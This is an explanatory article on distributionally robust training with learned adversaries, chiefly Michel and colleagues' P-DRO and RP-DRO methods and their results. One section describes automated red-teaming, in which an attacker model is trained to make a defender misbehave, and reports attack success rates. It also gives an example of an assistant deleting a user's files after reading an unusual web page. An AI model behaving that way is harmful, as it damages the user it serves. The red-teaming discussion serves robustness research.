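# Learned adversaries in robust training and automated red-teaming

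## What is a learned adversary, and why train a model against one?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a machine-learning model for conditions that may differ from those in its training data. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error on the training data. DRO starts with a set of distributions the model might plausibly encounter, finds the one on which the model currently does worst, and trains on that. The adversary is the part of the procedure that finds this worst distribution. In most versions of DRO, the adversary is just a formula that turns the model's error on each training example into a weight. A learned adversary is a second model, usually a neural network, trained to find the worst distribution.

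Developers of large language models now use a similar practice called automated red-teaming, in which they train one model to write prompts that make another misbehave. The two practices have separate histories, but in both, one model improves by finding the other's failures.

### Average loss and small groups

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on one example. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i when the model has parameters θ. Training on N examples normally means looking for the θ that minimises the average,

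(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

Most supervised learning still relies on empirical risk minimization, as *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) notes. This means training a model to minimize its average loss over the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. A model can therefore do badly on a small group while its average loss is low.

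Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the gap between average accuracy and robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on the worst-performing group in the test data. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Because the background predicts the bird in most of the pictures, a model can rely on it and still score well on average. A standard image classifier, trained to minimize average loss, had an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test pictures and a robust accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether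 one sentence follows from another, they were 82.5% and 65.7%.

The networks classified nearly all of their training examples correctly, even in the worst group, and the gap appeared only on new data. Changing the objective did little by itself. On CelebA, training on the worst group's loss left robust accuracy unchanged at 41.1%. It rose to 86.7% when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stops a network from memorising its data. Average-loss training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%. The robust objective therefore matters a good deal, but only for a model that still makes errors in training.

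Sagawa and colleagues also had to know which group each training example belonged to, which is often unknown. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that labelling data by demographic group is expensive and ethically fraught. Much of the work on DRO is about doing without such labels.

### The min-max game

DRO replaces the average by a worst case. The training problem becomes

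minimise over θ the maximum over q in Q of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where q is a distribution that gives example i the probability qᵢ. The sum is the model's expected loss under q. Q is the uncertainty set, the set of distributions from which the worst case may come (the optimization literature often calls it the ambiguity set). This is a game with two players: one sets θ to make the loss small, and the other, the adversary, picks q to make it large. If the conditions that the model eventually meets match some distribution in Q, its expected loss there cannot exceed the worst case that training minimised. That guarantee is the attraction of the method.

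The idea is much older than deep learning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The survey places distributionally robust optimization between two other traditions. Stochastic programming assumes a single known distribution, which is usually unrealistic. Robust optimization guards against the worst outcome, however improbable, and so tends to be too cautious.

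Everything hangs on the choice of Q. If it is too small, it leaves out the conditions that matter. If it is too large, it contains distributions on which no model could do well, and the training effort goes into those. The usual compromise is to take a nominal distribution p, normally that of the training data, and to admit every distribution within some distance of it. One standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

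KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The likelihood ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is the factor by which the adversary raises or lowers the probability of example i. The divergence is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q moves probability to examples that are unlikely under p. It is not symmetric. If p is uniform over four examples and q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(q‖p) is log 4, about 1.39, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because q gives the other three zero probability.

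Under any finite limit on the divergence, this asymmetry confines q to the support of p, which is the set of inputs to which p gives non-zero probability. If q puts any probability outside that set, KL(q‖p) is infinite. When the nominal distribution is a fixed training set, the adversary can therefore only reweight the examples in it, and can't put weight on an input that nobody collected, however badly the model would handle it.

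### Weights that follow from the loss

On fixed data, then, the adversary's whole task is to choose N weights, and with the KL divergence there is an exact answer. It is simplest to drop the hard limit and make the adversary pay for distance, so that it maximises

Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ − τ KL(q‖p)

The number τ is the temperature. A low value makes distance cheap and lets the adversary move further from the nominal distribution. Take p to be uniform over the N examples. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one example to another can no longer help, which means that ℓᵢ − τ log(N qᵢ) has the same value for every example. Solving for the weights gives

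qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

Each weight is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), where ℓᵢ is the loss and τ is the temperature. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) shows that putting these weights back into the objective removes the inner maximisation, so the model minimises τ log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)). This objective approaches the average loss at very high temperatures and the largest single loss as the temperature falls towards zero. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) shows that the min-max problem also reduces to a single convex minimisation when there is a hard limit on the divergence.

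If four equally likely examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 2, and the temperature is 1, the exponentials of the losses are about 1.11, 1.11, 2.72 and 7.39. These add up to 12.32, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights in the fourth column.

| Example | Loss | Nominal weight | Exponential weight (temperature 1) | Weight when only the worst half counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
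| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Expected loss | | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

The expected loss rises from 0.80 to 1.44. The KL divergence is about 0.31, which brings the adversary's penalised score down to about 1.12. At temperature 10 the weights would barely change, and the loss would reach only 0.86. At temperature 0.1 nearly all the weight would be on example D, and the loss would be 2.00.

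The last column shows another common choice, conditional value at risk, which comes from finance. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as a DRO problem in which no example may have a weight above 1/(αN). The adversary does best by giving the worst example the full permitted weight, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to one. The result is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses. With four examples and α at one half, the cap is 0.5, so C and D each get half the weight. Conditional value at risk therefore treats C and D alike, although D's loss is twice as large, and ignores A and B. The exponential weights change smoothly with the loss, but they have no cap, so at a low temperature one bad example can dominate training.

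Both schemes add little computation, because training already computes the losses. Levy and colleagues found that they could calculate the weights within small random batches of data with negligible error, even for batches of about ten. In their experiments, which included the large image collection ImageNet, this took between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that go through all the data at every step.

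### Letting a model choose the distribution

The weakness of these formulas is that they weight each example by its loss alone. Suppose two Waterbirds pictures both have a loss of 2. One shows a waterbird on land, and the model fails on it for a reason that applies to the whole group. The other is a mislabelled picture of an ordinary landbird. Both get the same weight, though only the first is useful to train on.

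Michel (2021) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, that such uncertainty sets are too pessimistic. They tend to include distributions that are extremely hard to learn or that look nothing like the shifts a model meets in practice. They often cannot even ensure that the right answer for each input stays the same when the frequency of inputs changes. Raising the weight of mislabelled pictures breaks that requirement, because such pictures carry the wrong label more often in the reweighted data than before. A high loss alone does not determine whether an example should get more weight or less. Li and colleagues' formula can do either, depending on the sign of the exponent, and on noisy data they use the sign that suppresses outliers.

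A learned adversary is a network that takes an example, such as a picture or a sentence, and returns a probability or a weight. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so raising the weight of one mislabelled landbird will usually raise the weight of other landbirds too. The model already gets most of those right, so this lowers the adversary's score. The adversary does better by raising the weight of a group of related failures. By choosing the network, the designer also limits the uncertainty set to the distributions that the network can express. This is the idea behind parametric DRO, which Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig introduced with a language model as the adversary.

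Some direct evidence supports the point about isolated oddities. In a follow-up on sentiment classification, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, 2022) replaced about a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Test accuracy fell by around 20 points for methods that reweight by loss, and by around 5 for a learned adversary. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't quite prove it, because a large enough network could in principle reproduce the formula's weights, including those on mislabelled examples. The learned adversary also takes more computation, because it is a second network to train.

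### Red-teaming, and two kinds of failure

In automated red-teaming, the adversary is a language model, called the attacker, that writes new prompts, whereas the DRO adversary described so far only reweights existing inputs. The defender is the language model that must withstand these prompts. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or an ordinary program, decides whether the defender's response is a failure. This verdict usually supplies the attacker's reward, much as the loss supplies the DRO adversary's reward. The standard measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which an attack works. Training the attacker can raise this rate substantially. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), it rose from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal the attacker had trained on, but only from 20.87% to 29.35%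 on other kinds. Some developers train both sides at once. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that trains against a varied population of defenders, which are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

An attacker can have a high success rate even when the failure is rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Success rates also don't measure how often ordinary users would send anything like the attacker's prompt.

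A common hard case is an input that appears often and that the model often gets wrong, such as a sarcastic review given to a sentiment classifier. A rare severe failure is a very harmful output that occurs with very low probability in ordinary use, such as an assistant deleting its user's files after reading an unusual web page. Training to minimise average loss gives far more weight to common hard cases. With illustrative numbers, a hard case that makes up 5% of inputs and has a loss of 2 adds 0.1 to the average, while a severe failure that occurs once in a million uses and has a loss of 1,000 adds 0.001.

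Ordinary testing has the same bias. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An adversary that searches for failures might find the rare, severe ones these suites miss, or it might settle on common hard cases, which are easier to find and earn reward more reliably. The question is which of these happens when the two models train together.

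## How can a second model learn the worst-case distribution?

Michel and colleagues presented parametric DRO (P-DRO) at ICLR 2021. P-DRO trains a classifier against an adversary, a language model meant to represent the text on which the classifier currently does worst. Training the two models this way is very unstable without modification, so most of the method consists of approximations that make training possible. Some of these approximations change what the adversary does.

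### A language model as the adversary

A language model gives a probability to any text. It does this by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it. Michel and colleagues put a special token for the label in front of each sentence, so that the model gives a probability to the sentence x and its label y together. Call this distribution q, and the language model's parameters ψ. The training problem is then

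minimise over θ the maximum over ψ of E_q[ℓ(x, y; θ)], subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ κ

where E_q stands for the average over examples drawn from q, and κ is a limit on the divergence that the experimenter sets. The uncertainty set consists of the distributions that this network can express within that limit.

In the main experiments, the adversary was a small six-layer transformer similar in design to GPT-2. It trained first on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on the labelled training data for the task. The resulting model, q₀, is the adversary's starting point and also serves as an estimate of p, the unknown true distribution behind the training data.

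The two networks then train at the same time. At each step the classifier's parameters move a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the adversary's move in the direction that raises it. No theorem guarantees that two neural networks trained this way will reach an equilibrium, or even that one exists. Michel and colleagues took encouragement from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a detector of fakes and often work well without such a guarantee.

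### The classifier never trains on generated text

Michel and colleagues decided against training the classifier on labelled sentences written by the generative adversary, though that would be the obvious way to use one. These sentences would be the classifier's only source of supervision, so if the language model began to produce nonsense, or glowing reviews with a negative label, the classifier would learn from them.

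They used importance sampling instead, which rests on the identity

E_q[ℓ] = E_p[(q/p) ℓ]

The average loss under the adversary's distribution q equals the average loss under the data distribution p if each example is weighted by its likelihood ratio q/p. Because p is unknown, P-DRO substitutes the starting adversary q₀, so each training example's weight is its probability under the current adversary divided by its probability under q₀. At the first step the two adversaries are the same and every weight is 1, so P-DRO begins as ordinary average-loss training.

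P-DRO reweights fixed data, as the loss-based formulas do, and uses the generative model only to compute one number for each example already in the training set. The distributions in the uncertainty set also cover sentences that nobody collected, because a language model gives some probability to every possible sentence, but the classifier is never trained on those sentences.

What sets it apart from the formulas is that, as with other learned adversaries, similar examples tend to gain or lose weight together.

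### The distribution the adversary aims for

The hard limit κ is awkward to enforce. After each update, the adversary's parameters would have to go back to the nearest point inside the limit, and finding that point is a difficult optimisation problem in itself. Michel and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty, so that the adversary maximises

E_q[ℓ] − τ KL(q‖p)

where τ is the temperature. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

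E_q[ℓ − τ log(q/p)] = τ E_q[log(p · exp(ℓ/τ) / q)]

Now define a target distribution q* = p · exp(ℓ/τ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)] is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The adversary's objective becomes

−τ KL(q‖q*) + τ log Z

The second term doesn't depend on ψ. Maximising the penalised loss is therefore the same as bringing q as close as possible to q*. (The original derivation carries an extra factor p/q₀ in the exponent, left over from the importance weights. Michel and colleagues treat it as a constant, and setting it to one gives the form above.)

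This target is the same exponentially weighted distribution that KL-based DRO derives by formula, without a second network. An adversary that matched it exactly would perform no better than the formula, so if P-DRO does better, its network must differ from the target in a way that helps.

### Why the divergence runs backwards

Minimising KL(q‖q*) means averaging over q, which causes two problems. First, to estimate the average, the adversary would have to generate sentences and the classifier would have to compute a loss on each. A handful of samples with widely differing losses gives a very noisy gradient. Second, q* contains p, and nobody can compute the true probability of a newly generated sentence.

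Michel and colleagues therefore minimised the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q*‖q). This one is an average over q*, which can be estimated from the training data with exponential weights. After dropping a term that doesn't depend on ψ, the adversary minimises

−(1/Z) E_p[exp(ℓ/τ) log q(x, y)]

This is the standard training loss of a language model, except that each example counts in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). The adversary is a language model in training on whatever the classifier gets wrong. A single step of P-DRO runs as follows:

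1. Draw a batch of real labelled examples from the training set.
2. Compute the classifier's loss and the adversary's probability for each one.
3. Update the classifier on its losses, each multiplied by q/q₀.
4. Update the adversary on its language-modelling loss, each example weighted by exp(ℓ/τ)/Z.

Computing Z exactly would take a pass through the whole training set, so P-DRO estimates it by averaging over the last few batches. Although the adversary is a generative model, P-DRO never samples sentences from it during training.

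Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the same reversal earlier, in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, when they trained speech-recognition and translation models to maximise a reward. Sampling from the model produced noisy gradients and few rewarded outputs, so they sampled from a fixed target distribution proportional to exp(reward/temperature). They point out that both directions have the same optimum, which is the target distribution.

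That holds only if the adversary can match the target. When it can't, the direction matters. Suppose the classifier fails on two kinds of review, and the target assigns a probability of 0.49 to each kind and a total of 0.02 to all other reviews. Suppose also that the adversary can express only two distributions. One puts 0.96 on the first kind of review and 0.02 on each of the other two categories, and the other puts one third on each of the three categories.

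| Adversary's distribution | KL(q‖q*), the original direction | KL(q*‖q), the reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In the original direction, the concentrated distribution is closer to the target, even though it almost ignores half of the failures. The even distribution is much closer when the direction is reversed, so reversal favours an adversary that covers every kind of failure in the target but also gives probability to examples that the classifier handles well.

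Michel and colleagues call the reversal "a rather crude approximation". The reversal also means the two players no longer compete over a single quantity. The classifier lowers a reweighted loss, while the adversary fits a language model to a target, which is related to raising that loss but not equivalent to it. DRO's worst-case guarantee no longer holds after these changes.

The changes make training more stable. Michel and colleagues showed this on a toy problem small enough to train in the original form. The data were 10,000 points in the plane from two clusters, one fifty times larger than the other. The clusters had different boundaries between the classes, so a linear classifier had to trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other. The adversary was a bell-shaped distribution that could only move around the plane.

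| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 84.7 | 49.8 |
| Original game, no limit on the adversary | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Original game, with a KL limit | 76.6 | 58.4 |
| Penalty and reversed KL | 77.0 | 64.3 |

Without a KL limit, training diverged every time. Adding the limit helped, but robust accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The final version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 points, but it both replaced the limit with a penalty and reversed the KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. All the robust versions that trained successfully lost nearly 8 points of average accuracy.

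### Choosing which classifier to keep

Training usually stops when the average loss on held-out validation data no longer falls. This rule suits P-DRO poorly because its classifier isn't trained to minimise average loss. A better measure would be the highest loss that any permitted adversary could cause on the validation data, but finding it would mean training a new adversary for every version of the classifier.

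Michel and colleagues chose which version of the classifier to keep by reusing adversaries from training. They saved the adversary at each regular evaluation, along with the starting one. They tested every version of the classifier against all the saved adversaries and kept the version whose worst result was best.

A penalty, unlike a hard limit, lets an adversary stray arbitrarily far if the loss is high enough. The rule therefore rejects any saved adversary whose estimated KL divergence on the validation data exceeds log 10 (about 2.3), the divergence of a distribution spread evenly over a tenth of the data. The estimate again uses q/q₀ as the likelihood ratio. Thresholds from log 5 to log 20 also seemed to work.

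Storing every classifier would take a lot of memory, so Michel and colleagues used a greedy version that keeps only the best classifier so far and compares each new one with it. It needs only each old adversary's weights on the validation examples. They chose between settings of the method in the same way, testing two finished classifiers against the pooled adversaries from both training runs.

### A sentiment task with a planted shortcut

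The main test was BiasedSST, which Michel and colleagues made from a standard set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added "so" and a comma to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. This doesn't change what a review means, but a classifier that looked only at the first word would be right 95% of the time in training. It would be wrong on every positive review with "so" and every negative review without it. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class begin with "so", which leaves enough examples in all four groups (positive and negative reviews, with and without "so"). The average accuracy still weights each group by its share of the training data.

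A language model can easily find this shortcut. After the token for a positive label, the starting adversary gives "so" a probability of about 0.05. If training raises this to 0.5, the weight of every positive review that begins with "so" goes up tenfold, regardless of the rest of its text or its individual loss. The weight of all other positive reviews falls by nearly half. BiasedSST is therefore a rather convenient test for P-DRO, because a single conditional probability controls the weight of the whole group, whereas real groups seldom share a first word.

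The experiment compared P-DRO's classifier, a small recurrent network, with four others. The first was trained on the average loss. The second used the exponential formula with a KL limit, and its final version was chosen by the same kind of stopping rule as P-DRO's. The third used automatically discovered topics as the groups. The fourth was given the true groups and trained on the worst of them, which gives an idea of what is achievable. Each figure below is a mean over five runs.

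| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.2 | 95.1 |
| Worst topic | 5.2 | 95.0 |
| KL reweighting by formula | 28.1 | 92.5 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 84.2 |
| Known groups | 67.7 | 77.9 |

The model trained on average loss learned almost nothing but the shortcut. P-DRO recovered about half of the robust accuracy that was possible with known groups, without using any information about the groups. This is a large improvement, but the P-DRO classifier's accuracy on its worst group was still below the 50% that random guessing would get on a task with two labels.

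P-DRO's mean lead over the formula is 7 points, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 9.4, so its advantage is uncertain. It also lost 10.9 points of average accuracy relative to average-loss training, while the formula lost 2.6. It would be hard to justify training a second network from these figures alone.

For one setting of the adversary, Michel and colleagues compared different stopping rules for choosing a classifier from the same training runs. The choice of rule had a large effect on robust accuracy, measured on the validation data.

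| How the classifier was chosen | Robust validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.0 |
| Best worst case against saved adversaries | 25.2 |
| The same, after rejecting those above log 10 | 31.3 |
| The same, in the greedy version | 32.2 |
| Known groups | 51.0 |

The runs contained classifiers with a robust accuracy of about 51%, but choosing by average error selected none of them. Choosing with the saved adversaries selected classifiers roughly 60% as good. Rejecting distant adversaries appears to help, though standard deviations of 10 to 13 points make the smaller gaps in the table uncertain. The rule made less difference when choosing settings than when choosing stopping points. For settings, average error gave 31.0%, and the saved adversaries with the log 10 cut-off gave 35.7%.

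The results also depended heavily on the adversary's learning rate, the size of its update steps. At the middle of three values, robust validation accuracy was 44.7%. A rate ten times lower gave 28.6%, and one ten times higher 25.6%. (The stopping comparison names the same middle settings but reports 32.2%. Elsewhere in the paper that figure belongs to a run that averaged Z over ten batches instead of five, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

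Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 0.001 mattered much less, with results between 39.7% and 44.7%. The learning rate seems to have limited the adversary more than the temperature did, even though the temperature is supposed to control how far the adversary moves. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of just 0.1 in loss changes an example's target weight by a factor of about 22,000, so nearly all of the target's probability sits on a few of the worst examples. An adversary that starts at q₀ and takes small steps probably never gets near that target.

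P-DRO doesn't seem to need a good generative model as its adversary, at least for text, because the classifier never reads the adversary's sentences. Michel and colleagues repeated the test with a small recurrent adversary that predicted text far worse than the transformer. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 227, compared with 49.8 for the transformer. P-DRO still reached a robust accuracy of 43.7%, higher than with the transformer. Michel nevertheless concludes in the thesis that reliance on good generative models limits where P-DRO is useful.

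### Toxic tweets

Because the flaw in BiasedSST is artificial, Michel and colleagues also studied a more realistic one, in toxic language detection on Twitter. In existing datasets, toxic labels correlate with features of English dialects that minority groups speak, and classifiers trained on such data amplify the correlation.

The experiments used two datasets of tweets. DWMW17 has about 25,000, of which 6% are labeled hate speech, 76% offensive and 18% neither. FDCL18 has about 100,000, of which 5% are labeled hateful, 27% abusive, 54% normal and 14% spam. Neither dataset includes dialect information, so an automatic classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. Each combination of variety and label formed a group, for a total of 12 groups in DWMW17 and 16 in FDCL18. P-DRO had no access to the groups. The model trained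 to predict the labels was again a recurrent network on DWMW17, but on FDCL18 it was BERT, a much larger pretrained model.

| Training method | DWMW17 robust (%) | DWMW17 average (%) | FDCL18 robust (%) | FDCL18 average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.2 | 69.4 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
| Worst topic | 45.3 | 61.7 | 16.5 | 80.5 |
| KL reweighting by formula | 54.1 | 70.5 | 17.5 | 81.2 |
| P-DRO | 69.1 | 69.7 | 30.3 | 79.9 |
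| Known groups | 74.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

The paper's best evidence for P-DRO comes from DWMW17, where P-DRO raised robust accuracy by about 16 points over average-loss training, with little variation between runs and no loss of average accuracy. The formula barely improved robust accuracy. On FDCL18, P-DRO again came first among the methods trained without known groups, but its standard deviation was 10 points, and it remained 25 points behind training with known groups.

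A developer might be able to label the groups in a small validation set. Michel and colleagues tested this, using the labels only to choose stopping points and settings. On FDCL18, average-loss training then reached 34.1%, which is higher than P-DRO's result without labels. P-DRO rose to 47.6%, ahead of the formula's 43.1%. On DWMW17, P-DRO fell from 69.1% to 63.1% when the labels were used, plausibly by chance, since there were only five runs and the groups were small. A few group labels for validation can apparently help as much as a learned adversary, although the two also work together.

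These tests concern common hard cases. The positive reviews with "so" make up about 2.5% of the BiasedSST training data, and an ordinary classifier fails on nearly all of them. In the toxicity tests, Michel and colleagues pooled all groups with fewer than 100 test examples because accuracy on such small groups is unreliable, but pooling hides how well P-DRO does on each of them. Since accuracy counts every error equally, none of the results measures how severe a failure is.

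### What changed after 2021

Michel and colleagues replaced their own method, P-DRO, in a 2022 follow-up that listed its drawbacks: it needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, it is slow, and it has many settings to tune. The generative models they tried on images were so slow that they left P-DRO out of that comparison. Their new version still uses a second network to supply weights, but that network outputs the likelihood ratio directly. The new version raised robust accuracy from 35.0% to 50.7% on BiasedSST and from 30.3% to 53.5% on FDCL18, so the 2021 figures are a poor guide to what a learned adversary can do.

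Wen and Yang (2026) object to the restriction to existing data in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*. They note that both versions stay within KL-based DRO, where the adversary can't leave the support of the nominal distribution. In their view, this wastes much of what a generative model can do. Their earlier method, from *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025), trains the predictor on samples that the adversary generates.

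Every method that reweights fixed data faces a more basic challenge. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that when a model has many more parameters than training examples, reweighting produces a model close to the one produced by minimizing average loss (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). *Contextures* (2025) details the conditions for a case in which the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. In that case, all the methods converge on the same parameters as training continues indefinitely.

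The theorem allows for P-DRO's weights changing during training, but it describes the end point, whereas P-DRO keeps a classifier from partway through. This may be why the stopping rule mattered so much on BiasedSST, where the same runs gave a robust accuracy of 0% or 51% depending on which version of the classifier was kept. This explanation also fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that training on the worst group did little for a large network until they prevented it from memorising its data.

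Weights computed directly from the loss are still used, including for large language models. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes WARDEN, which adds divergence-based reweighting to adversarial training. The attacks are small changes to a prompt's numerical representation, and WARDEN gives more weight to those that cause the highest loss, with little extra computation. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with its recent average loss. Because the weight depends on average rather than total loss, a small group of hard prompts can get as much weight as a large one.

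## Why can a weaker adversary train a better model?

In their 2022 follow-up, Michel and colleagues replaced P-DRO's language model with a network that outputs the likelihood ratio directly, and called the method ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO). RP-DRO had a higher mean robust accuracy than the loss-based formulas on all four of their datasets. This is odd because the formulas already give the adversary's best possible answer.

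### A network that outputs the ratio

P-DRO computed two probabilities for each example and divided one by the other. RP-DRO learns the quotient r itself, so the training problem becomes

minimise over θ the maximum over ψ of E_p[r(x, y) ℓ(x, y; θ)]

where ψ now stands for the parameters of the ratio network. Two conditions apply. The ratio must average one over the data, since otherwise the adversary could raise the loss just by giving every example a larger weight. The KL divergence, which in terms of the ratio is E_p[r log r], must also stay below a limit.

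The network takes an input and its label and returns a single number f, which can be positive or negative. The ratio is proportional to exp(f), so it is always positive. The adversary doesn't have to generate text or compute the probability of a sentence, so it can be an ordinary classifier network. On BiasedSST, the film-review task with the planted "so", the adversary had the same design as the classifier being trained.

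Averaging exp(f) over the whole dataset at every step would be too slow, so RP-DRO normalises within each small batch:

rᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

As in P-DRO, a penalty replaces the hard KL limit. The adversary maximises

Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ rᵢ log rᵢ

while the classifier minimises the first sum. Both networks take one gradient step at a time, simultaneously. The adversary again tries to raise the same loss that the classifier lowers, which was no longer true of P-DRO once it reversed the KL divergence.

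Consider a batch of four reviews, A to D, at a temperature of 1. The classifier does well on A and B. C is a positive review that begins with "so", and D is an ordinary review with the wrong label. Suppose the network has learned to output 1 for reviews like C and 0 for everything else.

| Review | Loss | Network output f | RP-DRO weight | Weight by the exponential formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
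| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Expected loss | 1.05 with equal weights | | 1.34 | 1.75 |
| Expected loss minus KL penalty | | | 1.22 | 1.45 |

The formula's weights are better for the adversary, but they put as much weight on the wrong label as on the real weakness.

Normalising by batch makes an example's weight depend on the other examples in its batch. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so RP-DRO becomes average-loss training. On BiasedSST, RP-DRO's robust accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4 and 44.2% with batches of 64. Average-loss training reached 33.0% in the same comparison but 2.2% in the main results. Michel and colleagues don't explain that gap, so RP-DRO's lead on this dataset may depend a good deal on the training setup or on how they chose the final model.

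### Results on text and images

The main experiments compared robust accuracy on two text and two image datasets, with five runs of each method. Only the known-groups method used group labels.

| Dataset | Average loss (%) | KL formula (%) | RP-DRO (%) | Known groups (%) | Change in average accuracy, RP-DRO against average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST | 2.2 | 28.1 | 50.7 | 67.7 | −8.5 |
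| FDCL18 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 53.5 | 55.2 | −4.9 |
| Waterbirds | 68.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 85.6 | +0.9 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 43.3 | 55.8 | 89.2 | −2.8 |

RP-DRO's most impressive result is on FDCL18, the larger set of tweets, where it closed about 95% of the gap between average-loss training and training with known groups, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. On the image datasets it closed about a third of the gap. Its lead over the formula on Waterbirds was 1.3 points, well within the variation between runs, and its standard deviation on CelebA was 9 points.

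### Why the exact worst case does worse

An adversary that fully solved its problem would only match the formula, so the advantage of RP-DRO's adversary must come from not fully solving it. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose each error has a loss of 1, each correct answer has a loss of 0, and the adversary can at most double the probability of any example. Two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of the data, but one makes errors scattered across groups, while the other gets a single group entirely wrong. An adversary that can reweight individual examples doubles the weight of every error, so the worst-case error is 20% for both classifiers and training favours neither. An adversary that can reweight only whole groups still reaches 20% against the classifier that fails a group, but it can barely get above 10% against the one with scattered errors. Training against this weaker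 adversary therefore favours the classifier that performs about equally well on every group.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) cites a general result that when the loss just counts errors, training against an unrestricted adversary yields the same model as minimizing average error. Real training uses smoother losses, so the equivalence is only approximate.

Michel and colleagues examined which reviews their adversary weighted most heavily after one pass through the BiasedSST training data. Positive reviews that begin with "so" made up 2.5% of that data. They accounted for 26% of the tenth of validation reviews with the highest RP-DRO weights, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. If the group is equally rare in the validation data, it could fill at most a quarter of any tenth, so the adversary had given high weights to practically all of it. The reviews with the highest losses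 included some that are merely hard to judge, such as one labeled negative that calls a film "an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss". This result comes from a single model early in training, but it fits the argument well.

### The label-noise experiment

Michel and colleagues proposed that the adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps training from fitting noise. On their account, a network cannot easily single out random mistakes, and simultaneous updates stop it from ever reaching the formula's solution. Both effects would steer the adversary towards systematic errors.

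To test the part about noise, they replaced each BiasedSST training label with a random one, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, the loss-based methods lost about 20 points of average test accuracy and RP-DRO only about 5. Under the loss-based methods, accuracy in every group moved quickly towards 50%, the level of guessing. Under RP-DRO it fell much more slowly, and at a similar rate in each group. (At 0.5 every method was down to chance. Random replacement should leave about three-quarters of the labels correct, so perhaps the procedure actually flipped labels.)

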